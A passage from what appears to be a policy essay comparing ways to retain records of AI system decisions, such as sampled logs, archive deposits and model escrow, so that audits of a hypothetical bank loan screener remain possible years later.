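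Auditors who still had the old decisions could likewise compare distant years directly, or apply a new rule to all the decisions at once. Kaplan advises organisations to keep every reply from a model so that a better scorer can rescore them later, and did this in the same study. The marine ecologist Loren McClenachan did something similar with old photographs of trophy fish from Key West in Florida. The photographs were not taken for science, but she used them to estimate the size of the fish and found that the average weight had fallen from about 20 kilograms in the 1950s to 2.3 kilograms in 2007. She could not have done this with a summary from the 1950s that called the catch "good".

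## Changes to retention rules that would cover fifteen years

Current law does not guarantee an equivalent of McClenachan's photographs for decisions AI systems make in 2035, but legislators could change that. They could start the retention period when a system is withdrawn, extend it after incidents, or require developers or operators to keep a random sample of decisions, place a baseline in a public archive, or preserve the model itself. Regulators, legislators and researchers have proposed some of these changes, while others are only inferences from existing rules.

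### Counting from withdrawal

In 2024 NTIA agreed that companies should keep documentation while they develop and use a system and for some years afterwards, but it did not say how many. In comments to the agency, the law firm DLA Piper suggested three years, and a group of music-industry associations suggested at least seven. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act, set the period at five years, but lawmakers have since dropped that rule.

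The EU could keep its ten-year period for technical documentation but start it when a system is withdrawn. If the bank stopped using the loan screener in March 2047, the software company would have to keep the file until March 2057. If the bank stopped in June 2037, the duty would end in June 2047, and a reader in 2050 might not find the file. With a shorter period, a system would have to stay in use longer for the duty to still apply in 2050.

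| Years kept after withdrawal | The system must stay in use until at least |
|---|---|
| 3 | January 2047 |
| 5 | January 2045 |
| 7 | January 2043 |
| 10 | January 2040 |

A hosted general-purpose model released in January 2035 would probably miss all four dates. If it lasted the median of about 16 months, its records would have to be kept for more than thirteen and a half years after withdrawal to cover fifteen years.

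The surviving files would also be a skewed selection. If a company withdrew a screener after two years because customers kept complaining, its file could disappear ten years before the file of a screener that nobody complained about.

Legislators would have to define withdrawal carefully, because the software company might stop selling the screener in 2037 while the bank went on using it until 2047. Counting the retention period from the last use would protect the file for longer, but the company may not know that date unless its customers have to report it.

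This change would help most with a trend check on whatever the provider tested in 2035, as long as the provider also had to keep old versions of the file. It would not add any real decisions to the record. Storage would cost almost nothing, but companies could reasonably object that they would not know at launch when their duty to keep records would end. A fixed period is easier to manage, especially for a company subject to several states' laws.

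### Keeping a random sample of decisions

The bank could keep one application in twenty for thirty years and delete the rest on the usual schedule. Soon after each decision, software would make a random draw and, if the application was selected, pseudonymise its entry and copy it to a separate store. In 2035 that would preserve about 10,000 of the bank's 200,000 applications, including about 3,000 refusals.

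The draw has to come after the decision, because a loan officer who knew which applications the bank would keep might read those more carefully. It also has to come before anyone knows which cases will matter. Suppose 8,000 applicants in 2035 lived in low-lying districts, and nobody at the bank thought of them as a group until the flood-risk debate of 2042. A random draw in 2035 would still have included about 400 of them, enough to estimate their refusal rate to within about 4.5 percentage points.

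Compliance staff choosing 10,000 important cases in 2035 would probably have looked for sex or age discrimination rather than flood risk. Someone studying flood risk later could not tell how that choice had distorted the figures for low-lying districts. A sample drawn in 2042 would probably come too late, because the bank might have deleted most of the 2035 log by then. People who choose cases afterwards can also leave out embarrassing ones.

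With a sample from every year, an auditor could do both a trend check and a history check on any question answerable from the log's fields. The 3,000 refusals a year would be enough to detect a rise in the breach rate from 5 to about 6.7 percent.

Linguists already do something similar with AI-generated text. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes collections of English and Czech text written by language models. Its compilers sample closed models while they are still available, because providers tend to change or discontinue them. They missed the original GPT-3, which they think is "probably lost forever". The collections don't include decisions about real people. The data-protection exemption for archiving and research only permits long storage, so a duty to sample such decisions would be an inference from it.

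Storage would cost almost nothing, as it would for the full log. The main expense would be guarding the key to the codes. Privacy advocates could object that the applicants never agreed to this and that some would still be identifiable.

The bank's lawyers might also object because a claimant could ask a court for the sample. A national statistics office might be a better keeper than the bank, because these offices already hold confidential data about individuals and have no reason to make the screener look good.

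### Keeping records longer after incidents

Some rules already extend retention when something goes wrong, as Germany's do for cars that crash. The National Archives of Australia wants agencies to be able to suspend automatic deletion during an inquiry, a legal proceeding or a disposal freeze (an order to stop destroying certain records). A twenty-year extension for AI incidents would have to be inferred from rules like these.

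Suppose the applicant behind entry 88213 proved in 2035 that nobody had considered the refusal. That one case would be enough to show that the bank broke its promise. With a twenty-year extension, the entry would be kept until 2055, so a reader in 2050 could find out how the failure happened.

As with the German crash data, these records would be a poor guide to how often failures happen. They could even make failures appear to rise when they hadn't. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people in both 2035 and 2050. In 2035 one in ten of them complains, but by 2050 a phone app has made complaining easy, and four in ten do. The archive would hold 100 failures from 2035 and 400 from 2050.

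Epidemiologists studying a rare disease have a similar difficulty, so they often compare patients with people who don't have the disease. A retention rule could use this method by keeping ten randomly chosen ordinary decisions for each incident. If 40 of 100 incidents involved low-lying districts, but only 40 of the 1,000 ordinary decisions did, a reader would have good reason to examine those districts more closely. The reader would still need the total number of decisions to calculate a failure rate, and that rate would include only reported failures.

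New York will publish a little of this information. Under the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate), developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. From 2028, a state office must publish anonymised totals every year. These totals may well survive to 2050, but they cover events such as deaths and loss of control over a model, so an unfair loan refusal would not appear in them.

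Longer retention after incidents would cost little because it affects few records. Companies would have the most to lose, since the records kept longest would be the ones most damaging to them. They might respond by classifying fewer events as incidents, so legislators would have to define "incident" and let injured people trigger the extension themselves.

### Depositing a baseline in a public archive

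In March 2035 the bank and the software company could jointly give the national archives a copy of everything needed to repeat their tests. The deposit would include the dated promise, the 60-second scoring rule, the 2,000 test applications in which only the postcode changes, the screener's answers, the scored results and the technical documentation.

An auditor in 2050 could complete the compliance check by applying the 2035 promise and scoring rule to recent refusals. For a trend check on the postcode question, the auditor could submit the old test applications to the current system and compare its answers with those from 2035, without needing the old model. For a history check, the companies would have to make a new deposit whenever they changed the model or the promise.

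Inflation makes test cases go out of date, however. At 2 percent a year, an income of €40,000 in 2035 is equivalent to about €54,000 in 2050. If the auditor didn't adjust the figures, the applicant would be poorer in real terms, and the newer system would probably refuse more often. The postcode test is less sensitive to this, because both copies of an application have the same income.

The companies would also know their own test cases and could train later systems to pass them. An outside auditor would therefore have to write some of the cases, and the archive would have to keep those sealed until the check.

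A deposit would also protect the evidence if a company failed. If the software company went bankrupt in 2039, the archive would already have its copy. A sale can endanger records too. Under the 2025 text of the RAISE Act, anyone who acquired all rights to a frontier model took over the seller's duties, but the amended definition of a developer omits this provision.

Governments already receive some documents about AI. New York's 2025 Senate bill required developers to send a redacted safety protocol to the attorney general and the state's emergency-services division. The amended law instead requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the new state office confidential summaries of some risk assessments, normally every three months. Neither version requires an archive to preserve these documents for decades.

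Researchers have proposed other parts of such a deposit. The preservation package designed by Ku and Siddiqui would contain much of the test evidence. Dong and colleagues want authors to explain how others could replicate their results after a model is retired, for example from published copies of its raw outputs. The idea of a legal duty to deposit all this with a public archive is an inference from these proposals and from the laws that require publishers to give national libraries a copy of each book. A government agency could start without a new law by putting retention duties in its contracts with AI suppliers, as the National Archives of Australia already advises agencies to do.

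The archive would bear most of the cost, because it would have to check the deposits and keep them readable. The same Australian guidance warns that keeping too many AI records makes the important ones harder to find, but one small package per system would largely avoid that problem. Companies would object to giving away trade secrets, but the archive could keep the technical file closed for fifteen years.

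### Preserving the model and its software

A researcher in 2050 with the working system of 2035 could ask questions that nobody had thought to test at the time. Ku and Siddiqui cite an earlier paper in which Siddiqui argues for "evidentiary model escrow". In escrow, an independent party holds something valuable and releases it only on agreed conditions, which for an AI model might include a court order or an approved study.

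Other proposals come from research and cultural heritage. Dong and colleagues call for public investment and open alternatives to secure lasting access to models. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* favors archiving open models whole, so that people can generate new text from them later, when energy costs less. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025) describes a European plan to explore long-term preservation of AI models, training data and supporting software such as PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI systems. None of these proposals would require the loan-screener company to preserve version 4.2, so imposing that duty would extend them to a new purpose.

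The archive would need to include the format in which the model had to answer, as well as its weights, instructions and settings. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* makes the same point about reproducing studies. If the bank used a language model that had to return a score between 0 and 1, a researcher who asked it for a written verdict could get different decisions from the same weights.

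Storage would still be fairly cheap. If the bank used eleven successive models between 2035 and 2050, each of 140 gigabytes, keeping them all until 2050 would cost about $3,000 at $20 per terabyte per month. Keeping them in working order would cost more. If an engineer spent two weeks every three years checking that a single system still ran, the checks would total ten weeks by 2050. Without them, missing software that the system needed might go unnoticed until 2050.

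Developers will probably object most strongly to this change, because every extra copy of the weights could be stolen. Regulators might share the concern, since the 2025 text of the RAISE Act listed theft of a frontier model's weights among the events that could count as a safety incident. As a compromise, a public archive could hold small systems such as the loan screener. Developers of frontier models would keep their own weights, which Anthropic calls a low-cost step, and let approved researchers run tests under supervision.

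A preserved model would allow a trend check on the system's own behaviour, and also a history check if the archive held every version of the model. The model could not show whether loan officers considered the refusals.

### Leaving the periods alone and publishing audits

Someone who worries about privacy might prefer to leave the retention periods as they are and require regular published audits. An audit in 2036 can help people the bank is refusing that year, whereas a study in 2050 comes too late for them. Many libraries and newspapers could keep copies of the published reports. A recent audit against the 2035 text could be enough for a compliance check.

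A yearly audit can soon be out of date, though. An employer in New York City that received its yearly bias audit on 1 October 2026, for a hiring tool built on Gemini 3.7 Flash, would have been using a different model under the same name a week later. Facchini therefore wants a new audit whenever the model changes, and wants providers to be required to announce such changes and identify the model version in every response.

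Audits also need to cover enough cases. In October 2026 Facchini tested six models on six start-up pitches from different industries. The preference for founders from elite universities appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who tested only that model on only the climate-technology pitch would have found no preference.

If a rule sets in advance what auditors measure, they can miss a bias that changes form, as the preference in DeepSeek's models did. A report that covered only the amounts the newer model gave to funded founders would look reassuring in 2050, and without the raw answers nobody could find the wider gap in whom the model funded. Facchini's 2025 data did not record which model had actually answered, which is one reason the change in GPT-4.1 remains unexplained.

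An audit requirement may be no easier to pass into law than longer retention. The final version of New York's RAISE Act leaves out the third-party audits that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Published audits protect people now better than any of the five changes would. They can support a trend or history check only if the auditors of 2035 asked the right questions. A law could reduce that weakness by making auditors deposit their test cases, raw answers and scoring rules, but that would amount to repeating the archive deposit.

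| Change | Compliance check | Trend check | History check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years from withdrawal | Adds little, because the file need not contain the 2035 standard | Provider's 2035 tests, if the system stayed in use until 2040 | Provider's account of changes, for the same systems |
| Random sample of decisions | Adds little to recent logs | Yes, for anything the log recorded | Yes, with a sample from every year |
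| Longer retention after incidents | Can prove individual breaches | Unreliable, because reporting habits change | Dates and details of known failures only |
| Archive deposit | Yes, because it preserves the 2035 standard and scoring rule | Yes, for questions tested in 2035 | Only with a new deposit at each change |
| Preserved model and software | Adds nothing, because the check concerns current systems | Yes, including new questions about the system, but not about its users | Yes, if the archive holds every version, but not for its users |
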